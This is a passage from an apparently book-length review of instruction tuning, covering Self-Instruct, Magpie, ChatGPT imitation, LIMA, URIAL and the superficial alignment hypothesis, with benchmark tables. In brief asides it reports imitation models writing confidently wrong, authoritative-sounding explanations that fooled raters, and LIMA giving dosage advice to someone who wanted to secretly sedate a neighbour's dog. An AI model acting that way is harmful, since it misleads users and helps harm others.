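The ranking of models reverses on dataset tasks, as coverage would also predict. On the 119 held-out tasks of Wang, Mishra and colleagues, the 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 62.0, while a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model scored 52.1. Crowdworkers rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference 77% of the time, against 65% for OpenAI's model. The paper calls OpenAI's model InstructGPT and describes it as a product of reinforcement learning, but the team used text-davinci-001, which was trained by imitation. This is therefore another comparison between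 models trained on different imitation data, and again the one whose training data resembled the test scored higher. Tk-Instruct also benefited from test prompts in the format it was trained on.

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) later varied only the data, tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on one collection at a time. They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and open-ended answers with AlpacaEval, which still used text-davinci-003 as its baseline. In the table, Flan V2 is a sample of the expanded FLAN collection. People wrote Dolly and Open Assistant from scratch, and ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users had shared.

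| Tuning data | Mean answer length (tokens) | MMLU score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38.7 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 45.6 | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | 212.5 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | 357.8 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Untuned LLaMA scored 42.3 on MMLU. Tuning on Flan V2 raised that score more than tuning on any other collection but produced the worst open-ended answers, whereas tuning on Open Assistant did almost the opposite. Combining Open Assistant with Dolly, Flan V2 and a set of worked reasoning problems lowered the win rate from 58.1% to 35.0% but raised the average over all the tests.

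*INSTRUCTEVAL* (2023) found a similar trade-off with Flan-T5. Further tuning on synthetic instructions from GPT-3 made the model much better at writing but worse at solving problems. All of these models learned by imitation, so the choice of data alone can take a model from very poor to competitive on open-ended requests.

The table also suggests an alternative to the coverage explanation, that the task collections teach a model to give short answers. *FLASK* (2023) looked at test questions whose reference answers had fewer than five words and concluded that a model tuned on Flan V2 fails at long answers rather than lacking ability. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, which AlpacaEval did not yet correct for in 2023, would exaggerate such a failure. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that win rates correlated strongly with the number of unique tokens in a model's answers.

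Length alone can't explain the differences, though. Dolly's answers are longer than Alpaca's, but the model tuned on Dolly won less often. OpenAI's demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts that labellers wrote and 88 for prompts from customers. These lengths are close to those in the task collections, yet the model tuned on the demonstrations easily beat FLAN.

The answers in the tuning data also matter. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's instructions but replaces text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's, and its win rate is 63.1%, compared with 21.9% for Alpaca. The GPT-4 answers are longer and probably better. The coverage explanation therefore seems right but incomplete, because the tuning data has to include good examples of the kind of answer people want as well as the kind of request they make.

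### From demonstrations to rankings

Adding human feedback, in the form of rankings, raised the win rate from 50% to 73.4%. Together, rankings and demonstrations made a bigger difference than model size. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had the prompt from the contest.

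But the rankings also came with more customer prompts. Customers had written about 80% of the prompts in the ranking data and all of those in the reinforcement learning stage, compared with 11% of the prompts with demonstrations. InstructGPT was thus trained on far more requests like those in the test, so the coverage explanation for FLAN's loss could also account for some of InstructGPT's win. To separate the effect of the rankings from that of the prompts, OpenAI would have needed a model tuned on demonstrations for the same customer prompts, using a similar amount of labellers' time. The paper has no such model. It does report that training InstructGPT took about 12 times as much compute as training the demonstration-tuned baseline.

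The choice of prompts also favoured InstructGPT. Customers had sent them to an earlier InstructGPT model, and people tend to ask a model for things it can do. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

A more serious worry is that the judges came from the same team of about 40 contractors who had supplied the demonstrations and rankings, so a model trained to please them should also please them in the test. OpenAI therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of particular labellers. It doesn't rule out a taste common to both groups, since the new labellers came from the same agencies and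 OpenAI set the guidelines. The paper reports this check for GPT-3 and OpenAI's own models, but not for FLAN and T0. The original judges were at least not simply repeating their earlier verdicts, because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Some evidence for the value of rankings comes from a test that labellers didn't judge. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI used models trained for the purpose to mark whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both. Demonstrations raised this only to 27%, while InstructGPT reached 69%.

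The demonstration-tuned model gave true answers 52% of the time, but nearly half of these were uninformative. Two other prompts, which told the models to say "I have no comment" when unsure, narrowed the gap between demonstrations and rankings, but InstructGPT still led by 49% to 26% with one and 32% to 21% with the other. Here too, the extra customer prompts may have contributed to InstructGPT's lead, but the lead can't be attributed to judges who had helped to train the model.

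Ouyang and colleagues also looked at whether instruction following generalised beyond the training data, which was over 96% English. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, while GPT-3 produced more story prompts. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote a story mostly in English. It also explained what a list in a short program was for, though not quite correctly.

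The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. The examples make it plausible that tuning on English requests carries over to other languages and to code. They can't show that rankings were responsible, because the paper compares InstructGPT's answers with those of untuned GPT-3, and the model tuned on demonstrations alone might have done just as well.

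## Instruction data written by language models

Paid labellers wrote the demonstrations that put OpenAI's model far ahead of the FLAN and T0 versions. A base model can already follow instructions to some extent, so it might be able to write such data itself. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 with Self-Instruct, which starts from 175 human-written seed tasks.

### How Self-Instruct works

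GPT-3 tends to continue a request with more requests, which makes it a poor assistant but allows Self-Instruct to use it to produce instructions. A program draws eight instructions from a pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 generated earlier, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list. One instruction it produced was to write a story with a person, an animal and an object as characters.

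GPT-3 next labels whether the new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this step includes 12 seed instructions that are classification tasks and 19 that are not. Writing a story is not a classification task because it has no fixed set of answers.

This label determines the order in which GPT-3 writes the rest of the example. For most tasks, the prompt contains finished examples of other tasks followed by the new instruction, and GPT-3 writes an input and then an output. For the story, the input was a programmer called John, a dog and a laptop. In the output, John finds a dog at the door, and it jumps onto the couch next to the laptop. This order works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence as the input, so most examples would have had the same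 answer. For classification tasks, GPT-3 therefore writes the possible answers first, and then an input to fit each one.

Finally, the program filters the results. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7. For two instructions of $m$ and $n$ words,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The story instruction has 13 words. If a later instruction asked for a poem but was otherwise identical, $L$ would be 12 and the overlap 0.92, so the program would discard it. "Write a short story about a person and an animal" has an overlap of only 0.61 and would get in. The filter blocks near-copies, then, but not variations on a theme. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, duplicate examples, and outputs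 that merely repeat the input.

The 52,445 instructions came with 82,439 instances (an instance is one input with its output), and the set cost about $600. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 92% of the instructions described a valid task and 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. For example, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code. In total, 54% of the examples passed all three checks, but this figure may be generous, because the paper's examples of valid data include directions for tying shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

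### What GPT-3 learned from its own text

Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on this data and tested it on the 119 held-out tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions*, scored by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100. They also tested it on 252 new instructions they wrote for everyday uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of the researchers rated the answers to these without knowing which model had produced each. The table gives one rater's counts, from Wang's later dissertation, and the other rater's results showed the same trends.

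| Model | ROUGE-L on held-out tasks | Acceptable answers out of 252 | Fully satisfying answers out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 75 | 44 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 104 | 74 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 161 | 112 |
| GPT-3 tuned on both of the last two | 51.6 | 137 | 83 |
| text-davinci-001 | 40.8 | 173 | 128 |
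| text-davinci-002 | – | 208 | 168 |
| text-davinci-003 | – | 222 | 192 |

Part of the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 probably comes from the model learning when to stop. Untuned GPT-3 tended to produce endless repetitive text, which greatly lowers ROUGE-L scores. A correct five-word answer followed by 100 irrelevant words scores only 9. An untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters, a far smaller model, scored 25.7.

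The results on everyday instructions are better evidence. Training on data that GPT-3 had generated itself, including the errors, led to more than twice as many acceptable answers as training on T0's human-made data. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions raised the score on held-out dataset tasks but lowered the number of acceptable answers from 161 to 137. Wang, Ivison and colleagues later found the same trade-off with LLaMA.

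The self-tuned model came within 12 answers, or about five percentage points, of text-davinci-001, which the paper calls InstructGPT. A gap that small on 252 prompts could be due to chance. Because text-davinci-001 had itself learned by imitation, the result shows that a model's own text can come close to replacing human demonstrations, but not that it can match RLHF.

The later OpenAI models did much better, though RLHF explains only some of their lead. According to OpenAI's model index, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), text-davinci-002 also learned by imitation, and only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons. Text-davinci-003 gave 61 more acceptable answers than the self-tuned model. Of these, 35 were gained between 001 and 002, before any reinforcement learning, and 14 between 002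 and 003. Wang and colleagues note that the newer models also used more data, so even those 14 can't be confidently credited to RLHF.

Much of the improvement came from the 175 seeds alone. After tuning on just the seeds, GPT-3 gave fully satisfying answers to 31.0% of the everyday instructions, up from 0%. Tuning on the complete generated set raised this to 44.4%, with little improvement after the first 16,000 instructions. On the held-out dataset tasks, performance levelled off after a few hundred instructions.

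### Self-generated and borrowed answers

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. If a model trained on answers that it had sampled for the same prompts, the average update would be zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

The sum is always one, whatever the parameters, so its gradient vanishes. Self-Instruct avoids this because the prompts differ. GPT-3 writes the answers with finished examples $c$ in front of it, and the tuned model has to produce the same answers without them. Leaving aside the filters and the exact way of choosing tokens, training minimises

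$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is untuned GPT-3. The effect of the examples moves from the prompt into the parameters. What the tuned model approaches is still GPT-3's own behaviour with a good prompt, and more data of the same kind brings it closer to that target without raising the target. This fits the plateau at 16,000 instructions.

Using a stronger model's answers gives the tuned model better examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 tuned on this version gave fully satisfying answers 54.4% of the time, ten percentage points more than when tuned on the original outputs and slightly more than text-davinci-001. Like Alpaca, it also learned indirectly from some of the human feedback used to train text-davinci-003.

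In the main Self-Instruct experiment, the teacher and the student were the same GPT-3, but later work often describes the method as learning from a stronger model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as an example of tuning smaller models on data from a stronger proprietary one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) group it with Alpaca as imitation of a stronger model. Their criticisms of training on another model's answers don't automatically apply to Self-Instruct, because in its main experiment GPT-3 was trained on its own.

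### Imitating ChatGPT

By early 2023, several teams had reported that small open models tuned on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and LLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from chat servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

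The first results seemed to confirm the optimistic reports. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Tests with answer keys gave a different picture. Tuning on the broad dataset did not improve the models' knowledge, coding or problem solving, and adding more of it did not help. Larger base models did better. The clearest figures are for Natural Questions, which asks for facts of the kind found in Wikipedia:

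| Tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation closed most of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Its 6,000 short questions and answers are unlikely to contain most of the facts needed for the test, so some of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The drop after broad tuning may partly reflect a conversational style poorly suited to the test, as Gudibande and colleagues suggest.

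The crowdworkers were misled because the models had learned ChatGPT's style so well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the model tuned on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when it answered again. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation model's answers to be authoritative in tone, the same as for ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, each with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly right and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the field could easily miss the errors.

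Imitation carried over more than layout. The tuned models stayed on task where the base models often had not, and they produced less toxic text because they declined some requests, as ChatGPT does. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge from pretraining, and that training it on answers it lacks the knowledge to support may teach it to guess. This is a limit of small base models as much as of imitation. The study included no preference-tuned LLaMA model, so it can't show whether training on comparisons would have closed more of the gap.

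### Instructions for existing text, and requests from an empty prompt

In instruction backtranslation, a model writes instructions for answers that people have already written. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with 3,200 human-written examples. They tuned one LLaMA model to predict the instruction from the answer and applied it to 502,000 web passages, so that a recipe, for example, might be paired with a request for it. A second LLaMA model, tuned on the same examples to predict the answer from the instruction, rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained on the best pairs and the original examples, used the improved model to rate everything again, and ended up with 41,821 pairs. The resulting 65-billion-parameter model won 83.7% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, against 62.7% for LIMA. The selected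 web passages were about 50% longer than the original answers, so the GPT-4 judge's bias towards longer answers may have inflated the win rate. The method needs no stronger model as a teacher, but it uses human ratings, because the researchers chose only original examples that annotators had ranked highest.

Magpie obtains both requests and answers from a model that has already been tuned. Developers tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the model's. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3 Instruct models only the first marker. Because these models still predict text, they continued with a plausible user request, which the program then sent back for an answer. The method uses no seeds and costs between $0.12 and $1.10 per thousand examples. The Llama 3 8B base model, tuned on 300,000 examples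 from the 70-billion-parameter model, reached a length-corrected win rate of 25.1% against GPT-4 Turbo. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, scored 22.9%. Adding DPO on 100,000 pairs chosen by a reward model raised the imitation-trained model's win rate to 50.1%. As with Alpaca, the teachers had been through preference tuning, so the 25.1% measures how much of that tuning's effect imitation can copy. Imitation copied less in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the imitation-trained model scored 47.9 and Meta's scored 71.7, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small share of reasoning problems among the extracted requests.

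### What limits generated data

Wrong or unsuitable answers are one limit of instruction data written by language models, and generating more data doesn't fix this. When Li and colleagues trained on unselected pairs of instructions and answers, more data did not improve instruction following, but with selected pairs it kept improving up to about 40,000 examples. The model that rated the pairs was not very accurate at spotting good ones, so even rough selection is worthwhile.

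Another limit is what the base model knows, though a test has to be chosen carefully to reveal it. Gudibande and colleagues found that ChatGPT data did not improve MMLU scores, whereas Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that ShareGPT clearly raised LLaMA's score. The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement, because Gudibande and colleagues included five worked examples in theirs. In Li and colleagues' tests, untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 54.8 with no examples and 63.4 with five. Their tuned model scored 59.0 with no examples, so tuning helped, but less than adding five examples to the prompt did.

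Generated requests also tend to resemble one another. In Self-Instruct, six of the eight instructions in every prompt come from the same 175 seeds. Xu and colleagues compared Self-Instruct with Magpie, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator for both. A base model tuned on 100,000 Self-Instruct conversations had a length-corrected win rate of 7.2%, while one tuned on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie conversations reached 22.0%. The Magpie set was three times as large, but models tuned on much larger public datasets also scored below 15%, so how requests are obtained seems to matter more than their number. *PIKA* (2025) likewise reports that models tuned on huge synthetic datasets often follow instructions only to a limited extent, and it emphasizes prompt difficulty over dataset size.

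Repeated self-training makes the problem worse. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a model repeatedly tuned on its own outputs produces less varied text and gradually gets worse at predicting human writing. Its vocabulary and sentence structure lose more variety than its meaning does. Self-Instruct largely avoids this because GPT-3 wrote all the data before any tuning, and every prompt included human-written seeds.

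As of late 2026, people no longer have to supply examples. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) generates instruction data for specialised fields without seeds or source documents. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) start with only a description of the dataset. They work for Adaption, which makes the system, and compared it with five models from other developers. At 200 examples its data was no more varied than theirs, but at 20,000 it was 37% more varied. If that holds outside the company's own tests, repetition depends a good deal on how a developer prompts the generator, and it may not show up in small samples.

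Human writing is still useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that synthetic data still tends to lack variety and inherit errors, and treats curated human text as a complement to it. *FineInstructions* (2026) combines the two at pretraining scale. Its developers turned real users' queries into about 18 million instruction templates and matched them with human-written documents, producing billions of instruction-answer pairs. Models pretrained from scratch on these pairs gave better free-form answers than models pretrained in the standard way on the same number of tokens.

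## The claim that tuning only teaches style

The small models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers learned its style but not its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues made a broader claim in 2023, citing as evidence LIMA, a model they tuned on 1,000 examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, which here covers both instruction tuning and preference tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a tuned model that explains the moon landing instead of adding more requests already had the facts and the ability to put them simply before tuning, which changed only its choice of format.

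If tuning only teaches style, a few good examples should be enough, since a model doesn't need many to learn a format. Large-scale preference tuning should then matter little, because the model would have nothing left to learn from comparisons. The argument could fail in several ways. Tuning might also add knowledge or skill. Other things people want, such as true answers, might take much more data to learn than format does. And even if tuning only selects among answers the base model could already write, it might take people's judgements to know which to select.

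### What LIMA achieved with 1,000 examples

LIMA's training data contained 550 examples chosen with the help of website users' votes, 200 wikiHow articles, 50 tasks from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and 200 prompts that the researchers wrote and answered themselves in the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers on 300 new prompts, and could call a tie if neither was clearly better.

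| Compared with | LIMA's answer better, or a tie | Other model's answer better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% | 35% |

The 43% of cases in which LIMA's answer was "equal or preferred" to GPT-4's include ties, so LIMA was further from parity than the figure may suggest. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time. If the crowdworkers preferred LIMA's answer about as often, 24% of the comparisons were ties and GPT-4 won three times as many as LIMA. With the same share of ties, the 65% against text-davinci-003 would mean that LIMA won 41% and lost 35%, a narrow lead.

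Even a narrow lead over an RLHF model is impressive for a model tuned on 1,000 examples. But the two were built on different base models, so LIMA may have won because its base model was better or because its examples were. The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because Zhou and colleagues tuned the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers liked the result less than LIMA. The researchers also increased the number of Stack Exchange answers used to tune a smaller model up to 16-fold, and ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness did not improve. A few carefully chosen examples can therefore beat many mediocre ones. But the researchers never applied preference tuning to LIMA, so their study doesn't show how much it would have helped.

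The best evidence that LIMA's abilities came from pretraining is how quickly it learned to hold a conversation. None of its 1,000 tuning examples had more than one exchange. In ten test conversations, LIMA could refer back to earlier messages, but it failed on 15 of 42 turns. For instance, when asked to rewrite an answer about travelling back to the moon landing as a fictional essay, it mostly repeated the answer. The team then added 30 conversations to the data and tuned the base model again. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model how conversation works, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

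Safety is a less convincing case. The training data had 13 examples of refusing all or part of a harmful request, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It was safe in only six out of ten cases when the prompt was malicious, and it tended to fail when the bad intent was implicit. For example, it gave dosage advice to someone who wanted to secretly sedate a neighbour's barking dog.

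Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that tuning Llama 2 7B on LIMA's data made its responses to a set of harmful requests more harmful. Its harmfulness score rose from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's chat version, which had been through RLHF, scored 1.00. In this case the 1,000 examples taught the model to answer but not when to refuse. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response.

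### Where tuned and base models differ

LIMA shows how little data tuning can need, but not what tuning changes within an answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer a request, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the matching base model the request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. They called a token unshifted if the base model also ranked it first, marginal if it came second or third, and shifted if it came lower.

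For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, meaning they were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The shifted tokens tended to set the tone or structure ("Thank", "However", "Remember") or begin a refusal. Most of the difference came early in the answer. In an explanation of the moon landing, a base model would be unlikely to open with "Great question!", but after "Neil", both models will presumably continue with "Armstrong".

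These results fit the hypothesis, but the percentages understate the change. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens would not be the base model's first choice, and about 16 of those would be outside its top three. Each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so a single different choice can change the rest of the answer. The method does not capture this effect because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's text so far, not from its own.

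A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is right. In the conversation about the time machine, LIMA eventually wrote that Buzz Aldrin stepped onto the Moon, followed by Neil Armstrong. The style is fine and nearly every word is correct, but the two names are in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues found a similar error when they tried to separate style from deeper changes. They trained only the last layer of a Llama 2 base model to match the chat model's probabilities for the next token. That layer turns the network's final internal state into those probabilities. They reasoned that it can restyle an answer but can't change how the model relates the parts of a problem to one another.

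One test question asked for the total cost of some pastries. The chat model and the restyled base model both worked step by step and got the same correct subtotals, $204, $160 and $330. The chat model added them correctly to get $694, but the restyled model got $894. The totals differ by one digit, which is also one of the tokens that differ between the chat model and its base. Counting shifted tokens gives this digit the same weight as a word like "However", even though the digit determines whether the answer is correct.

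*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, measures how much such tokens matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a program rewards correct final answers. The base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, but the team took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. This changed an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, and raised accuracy from 8% to just over 25%, about the same as the trained model's. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%. The inserted tokens mostly looked reasonable in context.

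Where the two models differed most, the trained model's first choice was still among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. So training mainly selected among continuations that were already likely under the base model, as the hypothesis predicts, but this selection tripled the score. The experiment shows that changing few tokens can greatly change the result. It doesn't show what preference comparisons contribute, because the rewards came from checking answers.

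### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning only selects a format, a prompt should be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens that they put before every request to a base model. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example requests with answers. The answers open by engaging with the question, list their points where appropriate, and end with a short summary. One answer is a gentle refusal to help somebody torture a friend who stole money.

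GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while Mistral's instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after Meta's RLHF. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the tuned version scored slightly higher than URIAL. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) reports a similar effect for Llama 2 13B. The model won 11.4% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 when prompted directly, and 78.4% with about nine relevant examples in the prompt.

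Preference tuning indirectly influenced URIAL's examples, though. Lin and colleagues modelled the examples' layout on the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and presumed that such models use lists so often because of human feedback. Their experiment shows that a base model can adopt this style from a prompt, but not that anyone would have known to ask for it without the feedback.

URIAL also did less well on MT-Bench, an established test of a model's first answer and a follow-up. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with their developers' tuned versions. The table gives results for five of them.

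| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL matched the tuned version only on the first answer, and only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both from the original study. It always did worse on follow-ups, usually by a wide margin. Some of that gap comes from the examples, which have only one exchange each. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B examples with two exchanges, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

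Some of URIAL's success owed more to the decoding settings than to the examples. Lin and colleagues had their models always take the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition. Under these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. With more random settings, the base model did much worse, while the tuned version did well under every setting. Tuning therefore also moves probability towards good tokens. Token rankings don't show this, because a token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.95 may have been the first choice all along.

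Adding examples to the prompt stopped raising first-answer scores somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, while instruction tuning on the same data kept improving them with thousands. With few examples, prompting could work better. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match the first-answer scores from 20 or 30 in the prompt. Tuning was consistently better on follow-ups, even though the examples in both cases had only one exchange each. Changing the model's parameters evidently teaches it something more general than the format of the examples.

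*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found a similar gap on open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's time management. GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B's helpfulness at 3.08 without examples, 4.34 with URIAL and 4.94 after Meta's tuning. The depth ratings were 2.36, 3.46 and 4.72. The tuned model's answers were about twice as long as those written with URIAL, which may have influenced the depth ratings.

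They then gave base models better examples and hints about what the answer should contain. The resulting answers were as similar to the tuned model's as the tuned model's answers were to one another. They take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it is good evidence that the base model can produce such answers. But the hints helped select the answers, which tuning normally does, so the result is less informative about how a model could learn to select answers without hints.

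### What keeps improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the case for the hypothesis relied too much on chatbot-style tests. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples for a particular task and scored them with objective tests. The score $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

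$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on the school word problems of GSM8K, $b$ is 7.66, so training on ten times as many examples multiplies the score by $10^{1/7.66}$, or about 1.35. Instruction following improves too, but more slowly. On IFEval, with training data full of detailed constraints, $b$ is 11.9 and the factor is 1.21. By the fitted curve, Llama 3 8B's IFEval score rises from about 46 with 100 examples to about 64 with 5,000. Training on Dolly, whose requests seldom contain constraints, gives a factor of only 1.12. A percentage can't follow a power law indefinitely, but over this range the scores don't level off after the first few hundred examples.

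To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the mistakes in wrong answers. Style and formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis would suggest. But reasoning errors kept declining up to the full training set of several thousand examples, an improvement that judging the answers by style alone would have missed.

A judge model can make the same mistake. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version answered 14.7% of the GSM8K questions correctly and the mathematics version 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answer in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. It did prefer the more accurate model on questions that require combining several facts. But much of the support for the hypothesis comes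 from preferences between chatty answers, and if the judge mainly rewards style, those preferences will make learning style look sufficient.

They also tested whether a model can learn new facts after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3 8B's training data, and wrote questions that require combining an event with another fact, such as who the father of 2023's most-streamed artist on Spotify is. Tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on these questions from 12% to 37%. The same tuning raised the accuracy of a copy they had first trained to reason in steps, on older material, from 27% to 55%. So a model can gain knowledge after pretraining, even if most of an assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining. Learning to reason in steps also changed more than the format of the model's answers, because it helped the model use what it had just learned.

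The restyled models of Chen and colleagues help to separate two meanings of "superficial". Changing only the last layer reproduced all of the gain in safety from Meta's tuning, on average 78% of the gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, and 58% of the gain in mathematics. By this measure a large part of tuning is shallow. But it doesn't follow that a few examples can teach that part:

| Llama 2 7B | True and informative answers on TruthfulQA |
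|---|---|
| Untuned | 34% |
| With URIAL's prompt | 41% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 42% |
| Last layer trained to match the chat model | 66% |
| Meta's chat model | 68% |

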